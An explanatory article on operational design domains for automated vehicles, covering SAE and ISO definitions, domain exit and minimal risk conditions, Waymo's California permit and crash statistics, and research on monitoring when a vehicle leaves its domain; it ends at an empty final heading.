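# Operational design domains: limiting automated vehicles and robots to familiar conditions

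## What an operational design domain is and how it limits novelty

An automated vehicle on public roads will eventually meet something its designers did not think of, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a roundabout. Nobody can list all such things in advance, because roads, weather, light, objects and other people's behaviour combine in too many ways. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) describes the range of possible surroundings as potentially infinite.

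Designers can limit the unfamiliar situations a machine encounters by restricting where and when it runs. A shuttle that only circles one campus, slowly and by day, will never face a motorway pile-up or a snowbound mountain pass, so its makers need not prepare it for either. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The idea began with road vehicles, and engineers also apply it to trains, ships and farm robots.

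The restriction is meant to reduce novelty, meaning situations unlike those for which the makers designed, trained or tested the system. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, describe how this helps with testing. It would take a huge amount of driving to show by experience alone that an automated car is safe, a problem car engineers call the "billion-miles" challenge. An ODD replaces an endless range of conditions with a set of parameters that testers can work through. Some novelty still remains inside the domain. The same researchers note that developers often cut off the "long tail" of increasingly unlikely situations there, because they judge the hazards they leave out to be unlikely enough.

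### The definition, and what it has to do with automation levels

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014 as J3016. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include place, weather and time of day, as well as things that must be present on the road, such as clear lane markings, or absent from it, such as pedestrians.

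One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that collects parts from a sea port and carries them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, also only by day. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables it includes, and the feature works as designed only while all of those variables are within their limits.

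Shakeri, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, finds SAE's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) too imprecise for safety work. SAE leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can interpret the same ODD differently and build to different limits.

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the ODD accounts for part of the sorting. Levels 1 to 4 have limited domains. Level 5 has no ODD limits, although SAE asks only that such a system manage what a typically skilled human driver could manage, so it might still pull over for a flooded road or a white-out. Below Level 5, what matters most for the present subject is who keeps the system inside its domain:

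- At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a person supervises throughout. That person also decides whether the conditions suit the system. (At Level 1 the system does only the steering or only the speed.)
- At Levels 3 and 4, an automated driving system does the whole driving task. By SAE's definitions its makers design it to monitor and enforce its own limits, and to refuse to start outside them. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when it reaches a limit, and a Level 4 system does not.

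A system at a higher level of automation can have a narrower domain than one at a lower level. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but on fixed tracks behind physical barriers, which provide most of their safety by keeping almost everything else out. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, because its surroundings are much less orderly.

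The manufacturer chooses both the level and the ODD. SAE notes that an ODD's boundaries may reflect expected revenue or the company's appetite for risk as well as technical limits. The vocabulary includes no test to confirm either choice. An ODD is therefore the manufacturer's claim about what it built, and other evidence must show that the system can handle all the conditions the ODD covers.

### What goes into a specification

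To write an ODD down, engineers need an agreed list of things to specify. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplies one in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard better known by its number, ISO 34503. It grew out of a free British specification, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, and keeps the same three top-level groups:

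- **Scenery** is everything with a fixed location: types of road, lane markings, junctions, signs, bridges, school zones. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in one place, even though it opens and closes.
- **Environmental conditions** cover rain, snow, wind, air temperature, airborne particles and light. Connectivity, meaning the data links on which a vehicle may depend, belongs here too.
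- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, which include other traffic, people on foot and the automated vehicle itself.

Each group is divided into more specific attributes. Under scenery, for example, the drivable area has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface, and the edge may be a painted line, a grass shoulder or a snowbank. The list of attributes for a road is long, and a list for a home would be far longer.

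ISO wants the boundaries to be objective, which in practice means numbers. A system that can handle only light rain should have an ODD that puts the limit at, for example, less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Attributes can also depend on one another. A vehicle might have a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h when it rains. (Khastgir gives the same pair of figures in miles per hour, so they are best read as illustrations.)

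Shakeri makes the limits more precise by writing each one as a statement that is either true or false at a given time and place. For example, a system designed for motorways, without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h has the conditions road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, and speed < 60 km/h. A computer can evaluate all three at any moment, and the vehicle is inside its domain when all three are true. The formula excludes a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h, although the English description includes it.

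The way a specification treats broad categories has a large effect on how much novelty it lets in. Under the ISO rules, including a general attribute also includes everything beneath it, so an ODD that simply lists "rainfall" covers cloudbursts as well as drizzle. Naming a zone also includes everything inside it except what the specification expressly excludes.

The other convention determines how to treat conditions that the specification does not mention. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish restrictive definitions, which include only what they list, from permissive ones, which include everything except what they list. The choice matters most for conditions nobody anticipated, which fall inside a permissive ODD but outside a restrictive one. A restrictive ODD is the safer default, but its writers must list every condition the vehicle needs to operate in, and any ordinary one they forget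 becomes a reason for the vehicle to stop.

Neither convention produces a complete description. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur where the vehicle operates, so it asks designers to build in a way to stop the vehicle or hand over control.

### Current conditions, domain exit and the minimal risk condition

An ODD is a specification that changes only when the maker revises it, while the weather and traffic around the vehicle can change from one minute to the next. ISO calls the conditions in a vehicle's immediate surroundings at a given moment the "current operational domain", and the conditions in the place where an operator wants to use the vehicle the "target operational domain". If an operator wants to run robotaxis in a city with three snowy weeks a year, the target domain includes snow even if the robotaxis' ODD does not. When the target domain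 includes conditions outside the ODD, ISO calls for extra measures to deal with them.

Staying inside the domain requires repeatedly comparing current conditions with the specification during a trip. The software or staff that do this are called a domain monitor. ISO 34503 explains why monitoring is essential but does not cover the requirements for it. Experiments must determine how well software can monitor the domain.

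Domain exit is the moment when actual conditions stop meeting the ODD. It can happen because the vehicle moves, such as by driving off the last mapped street, or because conditions change around it, such as when fog forms. A geofence, a map boundary that the software checks against the vehicle's position, guards only against exits caused by the vehicle's movement.

The exit from an ODD is less sharp than the definition suggests. SAE International describes a highway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by following its digital map and the car in front. When they fade again a little later, for longer, it prompts the person in the driving seat to take over. According to SAE, a brief change need not count as an exit, and the system determines when a change is serious enough. ISO's tidier method is to write the duration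 into the specification, so that an ODD might allow up to two minutes of heavy rain. With either method, the vehicle spends some time in conditions at or beyond the edge of what its makers planned for.

The right response to leaving the domain depends on the level of automation. With driver assistance, the supervising person takes over the driving. A Level 3 system issues a takeover request for the person to resume driving, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so. A Level 4 system must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. It may stop on the hard shoulder, back at the depot or, if nothing better is available, in its current lane. ISO also includes the option of continuing in a degraded mode with reduced performance. It says the monitor should forecast an approaching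 boundary early enough to leave time for any of these responses.

The safety argument depends on this step, because evidence that a vehicle is safe inside its ODD does not show that it is safe outside. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* states that confining the safety case to the ODD is valid only if the system has strategies for remaining there throughout its operations. The paper also argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because a vehicle with a failing sensor or a failed computer may no longer be able to reach the best one. SAE allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it carries out this manoeuvre, so the vehicle may have to look for a safe place to stop in conditions that the ODD excludes.

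### A small specification for a shuttle

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a university buys a driverless shuttle for its campus. This type of vehicle falls under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), which covers low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, caps their speed at 32 km/h and defines daytime as light of more than 2,000 lux. The shuttle's ODD uses that daylight threshold and the 2.5 mm limit for light rain, but sets a lower top speed. Its limits appear below beside the conditions at two times on the same day.

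| Attribute | Limit in the ODD | Tuesday, 11:00 | Tuesday, 16:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The marked 3 km campus loop | On the loop | On the loop |
| Speed | No more than 25 km/h | 18 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm per hour | 1 mm per hour | 4 mm per hour |
| Daylight | More than 2,000 lux | 9,000 lux | 3,000 lux |
| **Result** | All four must hold | **Inside** | **Outside** |

The shuttle may run at eleven o'clock but not at half past four, when the rain is too heavy, even though it is still on its route, within its speed limit and in adequate light. If it was already carrying passengers when the rain grew heavier, it made a domain exit while still on its route.

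Under the ISO standard for such shuttles, the system waits in standby before a trip and starts only once it has verified that the ODD conditions hold and a dispatcher has told it to start. During the trip, an "imminent violation of ODD" ends active driving, as does a system failure or a hazard that the vehicle cannot handle. The shuttle then stops, and it returns to standby only after the dispatcher confirms. The dispatcher can also act sooner, for instance by lowering the maximum speed on a wet day. Such a limit, which an operator or regulator adds within the ODD and can change from day to day, is called an operating restriction.

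Suppose it snowed overnight and the morning is clear. The shuttle is on the loop at 15 km/h, in good light and with no rain, so all four checks pass even though snow covers the road. Under a restrictive reading, the shuttle would stay parked because the specification doesn't list snow. A monitor that only evaluates the four statements would let it drive. ISO requires a shuttle maker to specify at least nine attributes, and the four lines above omit several of them, including road conditions, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and possible fixed obstacles in the path. Adding a line about the road surface would deal with the snow.

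Adding limits to an operational design domain (ODD) cannot exclude every unfamiliar situation. Even when every limit is satisfied, a drama society might be wheeling a papier-mâché whale across the vehicle's permitted route, which is still within the domain. SAE International expects such cases. In one of its examples, a driverless vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks within its ODD, cannot proceed, and contacts a person elsewhere, who gives it a new path around them. This is remote assistance, in which the person only advises the vehicle and the vehicle continues to do all the driving.

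### The effect in numbers

A short calculation with invented figures shows why excluding a few conditions can remove a large share of the novelty. It counts how often a vehicle that could in principle drive in any weather meets an unfamiliar event, meaning a situation unlike anything in its design or testing. Most of these events will end harmlessly, so the number of crashes would be much smaller.

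| Weather | Share of miles | Unfamiliar events per 100,000 miles | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Heavy rain | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| **All weather** | **100%** | | **7.3** |

The overall rate is the average of the rates in each kind of weather, weighted by miles driven: 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.3 events per 100,000 miles. Snow accounts for 5% of the miles but more than two thirds of the events.

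If the maker excludes snow from the ODD, 2.3 of the original 7.3 remain, spread over 95% of the original miles, so the new rate is 2.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.4. Excluding heavy rain as well leaves only clear weather, at a rate of 1. Excluding snow lowers the rate by 4.9 and removes 5% of the miles, while excluding heavy rain lowers it by another 1.4 and removes a further 15%. Together, the exclusions remove a fifth of the miles, and on days with snow or heavy rain, passengers wait or somebody else drives them.

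The rate falls by 86% but does not reach zero. The vehicle still meets about eight unfamiliar events in the 800,000 clear miles that remain out of every million. Restricting the ODD further, to slower roads or familiar streets, would lower the number again, but any system that learns from examples can be expected to meet some unfamiliar events. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that such a system will always have shortcomings that ordinary bug-fixing cannot remove, and that testers should therefore judge it statistically.

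Wiesbrock also shows how far an average can mislead when it is based on the wrong mix of cases. If an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% on the true mix of the two animals in Germany. The vehicle's rate of 7.3 likewise depends on the mix of conditions. In a town where snow accounts for 20% of miles and clear weather for 65%, the rate triples to about 22 with no change to the software. A record of safe driving in one place is therefore weak evidence about another, unless the ODD excludes the conditions that differ.

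The calculation also holds only if the vehicle detects every exit from its domain. Suppose the maker excludes both heavy rain and snow, but the monitor misses a tenth of each, so the vehicle still drives 1.5% of the original miles in heavy rain and 0.5% in snow. Unfamiliar events then total 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 1.45 over 82% of the original miles, a rate of about 1.8 instead of the specified 1. Most of the increase comes from the few miles driven in snow, which add more than half as many unfamiliar events as all the clear-weather driving.

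## Waymo's California permit: a broad approved domain and narrower daily limits

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By January 2026 it was selling more than 450,000 rides a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. California requires driverless robotaxi companies to state their ODD and get approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV approved an expanded ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo reproduced it in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission. The approved ODD is about two pages long and excludes very few conditions.

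| Subject | Inside the approved ODD | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Every type that a ride-hailing or delivery service can reach, from freeways to driveways | Nothing |
| Speed | All speed limits | Nothing |
| Time | All hours of day and night | Nothing |
| Weather | All rain, fog "and other conditions" | Driverless operation in widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Area | The San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California | The rest of the state |

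The weather entry allows all conditions except those it names, so hail, wildfire smoke and a flooded underpass all appear to be permitted. It also contains no numbers, although ISO wants objective boundaries. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a town with clear main roads and icy side streets has "widespread" ice. Waymo sets no cut-off for rain or fog, and instead says its system tends to drive more slowly as either gets heavier.

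Only the map narrows the domain much, and the November approval greatly enlarged the mapped area. Before then, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The domain's other entries were already as broad in March 2025, when the DMV approved the version in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025). Waymo's first California permit to test without a safety driver, in 2018, was narrower and covered highways with speed limits of 65 miles per hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

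### What the permit requires

California rewrote its rules for automated vehicles in April 2026, after approving Waymo's enlarged domain. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list any restricted conditions, such as bad weather, and describe how the vehicle reacts to them. Waymo's ODD includes nearly everything except areas off its map and widespread snow or ice, so its certificate mainly covers the vehicles' ability to stay on the map and recognise those conditions.

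A company needs new DMV approval before it adds a type of road, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enters a new area, changes its approved hours, adds a vehicle model, removes a restricted condition or changes its automation level. Waymo is already approved for all roads, speeds and hours, so in practice it needs new approval to expand its area, add a vehicle model or drive in snow.

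For such a change, the California DMV asks for an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and at least 25,000 automated test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. The minimum is 50,000 miles for a first permit, and higher for heavy lorries. Waymo says its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it covers 25,000 in a few hours. Driving that distance could not cover every combination of road, weather and hour across half a state, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

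Waymo needs approval from the DMV to operate its vehicles on public roads and separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers in them. CPUC requires an active DMV permit and a Passenger Safety Plan, which describes how the company will minimise risks to riders.

For this second step, Waymo filed its updated plan with the commission as an advice letter on 28 January 2026, and opponents protested. The commission's staff suspended the letter for further review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In May the company added material on keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars and on protecting riders when service breaks down. The commission approved the letter on 14 August, according to CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026), nearly nine months after the DMV approved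 the domain. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) calls the result Waymo's biggest expansion so far.

### Dynamic operating parameters

The ODD entry "Dynamic Operating Parameters" allows Waymo to run a cautious service within this broad domain. Waymo reserves the right to change the limits for some or all of its cars at various times. Its examples are restrictions at certain hours, around certain road features and in certain weather, and a later passage adds geographic areas. Waymo can tighten or relax these operating restrictions, which include limits on service during floods, without a new permit.

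Suppose Waymo keeps its cars off a steep street one evening until the rain stops. The street and the rain are both still inside the ODD. The company has only changed an instruction to the fleet, which it can withdraw the next morning.

The same entry determines when a car should stop. Waymo designs the system to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the car meets conditions outside "the applicable operating parameters". The trigger is therefore the narrower set of limits in force at the time, while the DMV's certificate concerns the outer boundary. A car that strayed onto the steep street in the rain would break Waymo's instruction but remain within the state-approved domain.

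The California DMV could still act in that case. It can demand information about domain exits, operations that pose an unreasonable risk, and incidents that the public credibly reports. It can also restrict a company's ODD by area, road type or weather, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November 2026, as Sataua reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026).

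California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says local emergency officials can act faster by sending an electronic message that closes an area to automated vehicles, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### How Waymo relaxes its own limits

Because the permit leaves so many decisions to the operator, how Waymo decides to relax a restriction matters more than the wording of the ODD. Waymo describes its technology in its filing as "highly transferable to new environments", but still promises a "thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area, followed by continuous monitoring and gradual expansion.

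The company gave its fullest public description of such a process for winter weather, in Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the problem into distinct conditions. Falling snow, slush, tyre tracks, ploughed roads and ice each affect a car differently. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
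2. They build one system meant to work everywhere, instead of a separate one for each city. Heated, self-cleaning sensors stay clear, and software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road. When the car detects less grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking.
3. They test the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Closed courses let them provoke a loss of traction on ice. Simulation lets them rehearse events too rare to wait for, such as the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans early in 2025.
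4. Once the system passes the company's safety review, Waymo opens the service with guidelines about the local conditions in which the cars will run.

The third step reduces novelty by letting the makers prepare for some rare situations, but only those that somebody thinks to simulate. The account also omits how much evidence is enough and what failure rate would keep the cars off the road. Waymo has published a separate paper on the acceptance criteria in its safety reviews, but neither the ODD nor the winter account gives a threshold for snow. In California, the approved ODD still contains the exclusion, so passing the company's own tests would not be enough to lift it.

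Waymo's public service at first avoided freeways, which made some journeys much slower. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a race across the Phoenix area soon after Waymo expanded its service there in May 2023. A Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished the 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55 minutes on ordinary streets.

The DMV had approved freeways as part of Waymo's Californian ODD by March 2025, but Waymo carried only employees and guests on them until it admitted the public on 12 November. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles, further testing and work with safety officials as the basis for opening the service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that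 the first passengers had opted in to new features and could take freeway trips at any hour.

### What the public can learn about today's limits

The approved ODD and its map are public. The California DMV's online table, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, also summarises the approved areas, hours, weather and speeds. Its entry for Los Angeles and neighbouring cities lists "All Speeds" and "All times of day and night". Waymo publishes maps of where it currently offers rides, which cover a smaller area than the permit. It also announces major changes, and in late October 2026 it said it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas, three of them in California.

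None of these sources lists the other restrictions in force on a given day. A San Francisco resident can find out that the ODD includes rain and that Waymo serves their address, but not which streets the company has told its cars to avoid or how hard it would have to rain before service stopped. If the app suggests a slow route, the reason might be a safety restriction or traffic.

The deployment rules do not require companies to publish these settings. Local authorities receive somewhat more information than the public because manufacturers must send them a list of the roads their vehicles will use, the days and times of operation, and the ODD. The DMV receives quarterly reports on mileage and immobilised vehicles. These reports may show that a restriction failed, but they do not record which restrictions applied.

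### The crash record

Waymo's main evidence that its approach works is a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It says its vehicles had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo says it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

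| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All** | **271.3** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **−82%** |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Both sets include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

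Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag, for which Waymo makes no such correction, are also down by 82%.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on few events. It amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo leaves a crash out of this count if it cannot obtain the police report in time, and it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

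Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua in an interview for *Fortune* that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools its software versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. It points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. This reduces the problem, but the pooled data still do not measure the safety of the latest version alone.

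### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of the ODD

A low crash rate could come from good driving, avoiding difficult conditions, remote assistance when the software has low confidence, or a combination of these. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to compare the same software with and without its restrictions, and no one has run an unrestricted Waymo fleet to make that comparison.

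Waymo's adjustment for location removes part of the effect, since it compares the cars with people driving in the same districts. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, and the benchmark includes human driving in whatever weather occurs there. Suppose, for example, that people have 3 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 9 in storms, and that storms account for a tenth of their miles. Their average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. A robotaxi that drives as well as they do but stays parked in storms has a rate of 3, which is 17% lower.

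Avoidance on that scale could not produce all of Waymo's result. If the cars avoided a tenth of all human miles and otherwise drove like people, those miles would have to contain about 84% of human injury crashes to yield an 82% reduction. That is very unlikely for a service that runs day and night, in rain and fog. Most of the advantage on surface streets probably comes from how the cars drive, including the help they get from remote staff, and the restrictions add an unknown amount.

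Crash counts are also a poor measure of how often a car meets unfamiliar conditions, because it can misread a scene without hitting anything. Waymo says the incidents behind the freeway ban caused no collisions or injuries.

Outside researchers can download Waymo's crash list and its mileage for each small square of the map. The published files do not include a log of which restrictions applied, where and when, with the miles driven under each. Researchers would need that log to estimate the effect of the restrictions.

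## Experiments in detecting when a system leaves its domain

For conditions such as snow, the certificate that California requires of manufacturers is only as reliable as the vehicle's ability to recognise the boundary of its ODD while driving. ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring or the basic procedures for testing each attribute, so researchers have had to work out how to build a monitor and measure its mistakes.

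ISO's general guidance allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring during trials. It recommends tests inside the domain, across its boundary and beyond it, including a check that the system cannot be started outside the domain.

### How a domain monitor works

A monitor repeats the same four steps throughout a trip:

1. It reads the current value of each attribute in the specification from a digital map, satellite positioning, the vehicle's own sensors or a weather service.
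2. It compares each value with its limit.
3. It allows a margin, because measurements contain errors and a vehicle needs time to react.
4. If a value is too close to its limit, it restricts the driving (for example, by lowering the top speed), issues a takeover request or starts a stop.

Suppose an ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, and fog is cutting visibility by 5 metres every second. If the vehicle needs 10 seconds to find a place to stop and pull in, the monitor must act when visibility is still 200 metres, 50 metres above the limit. If it acts only at the limit, the vehicle will drive outside its domain for 10 seconds.

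Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, turn this reasoning into a speed limit for rain. Rain shortens the distance at which lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser pulses, can detect an object. It also makes the road slippery. Their monitor finds the speed at which the car can just stop within the distance its lidar can see:

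detection distance = (v + ρa)² ÷ 2μg + vρ + ½ρ²a

In this formula, v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes that, in the worst case, the car keeps accelerating during the response time and then brakes as hard as the road allows.

With illustrative values of half a second for ρ, 2 m/s² for a and 0.5 for μ, a detection distance of 120 metres permits a speed of about 112 km/h. If rain halves the distance to 60 metres, the permitted speed falls to about 76 km/h. The monitor then uses either this speed or the speed at which the tyres would start to float on the water, whichever is lower.

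The comparison in step 2 is trivial for a computer, so most of the difficulty lies in step 1. Some attributes are much easier for a vehicle to read than others.

| Attribute | Usual source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Little |
| Position | Satellite positioning and map | Weak signals among tall buildings and in tunnels |
| Time of day | Clock | None |
| Rain | Rain sensor, lidar, weather service | A forecast covers a district, not a street |
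| Visibility | Camera, lidar | The sensor that judges the fog is looking through it |
| Road surface | Camera, lidar, wheel slip | Ice can look like water, and wheels slip only once the car is on it |
| Temporary works | Camera, map updates | The map may be older than the cones |

The visibility problem is especially important for systems that depend on cameras, such as Tesla's.

Yu and colleagues detect road damage by fitting flat planes to lidar measurements of the road. Their monitor treats clusters of points too far from the plane as possible potholes. A simple model of the suspension then estimates how badly each one would shake the car, and the monitor suggests a different lane or a lower speed. They demonstrated this in simulation.

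A vehicle can detect changes to the road layout by comparing what it sees with its map. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, checks observed lane markings and landmarks against a detailed map. Disagreements go into a Bayesian network, a model that combines several uncertain clues, to estimate the probability that the vehicle has left its domain. Sun tested the classifier in a simulated town and on data from real operation, which few other experiments in this field have used.

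Safety depends on more than a correct reading of conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides its safety argument for automated lorries that drive between freight hubs into claims that can fail separately. The monitor must classify each condition correctly, it must conclude from those conditions that the lorry has left the domain, and that conclusion must trigger the manoeuvre. For the first claim, the paper suggests that the operator keep tracking, after the lorries enter service, how often the system misses snowfall.

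### Restricting the domain when a part fails

A vehicle can also become unfit for its surroundings without any change in them. A car with a broken headlight should not drive at night, even if its ODD allows it. In 2018, Ian Colwell, then at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and four colleagues proposed a way to handle this problem. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes the design and a working version built for the university's research vehicle.

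During a trip, the software can shrink its copy of the ODD to what Colwell calls a restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the four parts that manage this domain. Health monitors check the vehicle's components and report faults to a manager, which determines the restrictions needed given the remaining capabilities. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is within the restricted domain. It sends the result to a supervisor, which selects how the vehicle should operate and can trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

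*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) recounts one of Colwell's examples, in which a sensor fault shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can then continue in part of its ODD instead of stopping at once. If the fault cut the range from 120 metres to 60, for instance, the stopping-distance formula would require the car to stay below about 76 km/h, which would exclude fast motorways but still allow city streets.

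The car's software sets the limit during the trip, based on the car's own condition. This approach otherwise resembles Waymo's practice of running a cautious service inside a broad permit, and it avoids many unnecessary stops. *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Colwell's co-author Czarnecki, pairs this approach with a second, simpler driving system that can take over if the main one fails.

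The health monitor is the weak point. If dirt on the cover halves a lidar's range but its status signal still indicates normal operation, the manager does not restrict the domain. The proof of concept showed that the architecture can run on a real vehicle, but measuring how often the restricted domain is too large would require a separate test with many kinds of partial failure.

Later work has focused on what happens after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites evidence that when and how a vehicle stops affects safety, so engineers should not treat a vehicle as simply working or not working.

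### Reading the domain from camera images

Building a separate detector for every attribute in an ODD would take enormous effort. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text together, could reduce this work because it can check images for a condition described in words, and engineers can edit the description if the ODD changes.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this idea without any training for the task. They collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 concepts. The concepts include traffic signs, road markings, scenery, weather and conditions that make driving harder, such as hard-to-read signs. They left out moving objects, for which good detectors already exist.

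They first tried nine ways of instructing one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and measured recall, the share of photographs in which the model named the right concept. A plain list of all 232 concepts gave a recall of 40%. The best method, which reached 73%, divided the work among five "experts" (one for signs, one for weather and so on), each with definitions and a sequence of observations to make before answering. For heavy rain, the weather expert looked for visible precipitation and then judged its intensity.

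Two other methods had lower recall than the plain list. Recall fell to 36% when the model was asked to check its own answers, and to 22% when it was asked to identify the type of road first and then consider only concepts that suit that road. In the second method, a mistake about the road ruled out the right answer before the model had considered it. A monitor for an ODD with conditional limits could have the same problem, because it won't apply the limits for a motorway if it fails to detect that it is on one.

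The researchers used the best method to compare four models on their own photographs and on Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street scenes with fewer, more common categories. On Mapillary Vistas, they could also measure precision, the share of a model's detections that were correct.

| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, street scenes | Precision, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 98% | 71% |
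| GPT-4o | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 80% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 94% | 46% |

The street-scene results look much better, but they mostly concern roads, buildings and ordinary signs. An ODD monitor is needed most for unusual conditions, and even the best model missed more than a quarter of them. Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models are not good enough to work alone as a monitor in a car. They recommend using them to check a route in advance or prepare simulations, where a person can correct the errors.

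Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to driving. Each photograph shows its concept clearly, and most were taken in the middle of the day. Each has only one label, so the test could not count false alarms on the 232 concepts. The best method uses more than 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) of instructions per image and sends the image to the model five times, which would be slow and costly in a moving car. However, all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

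### Learning the boundary from data

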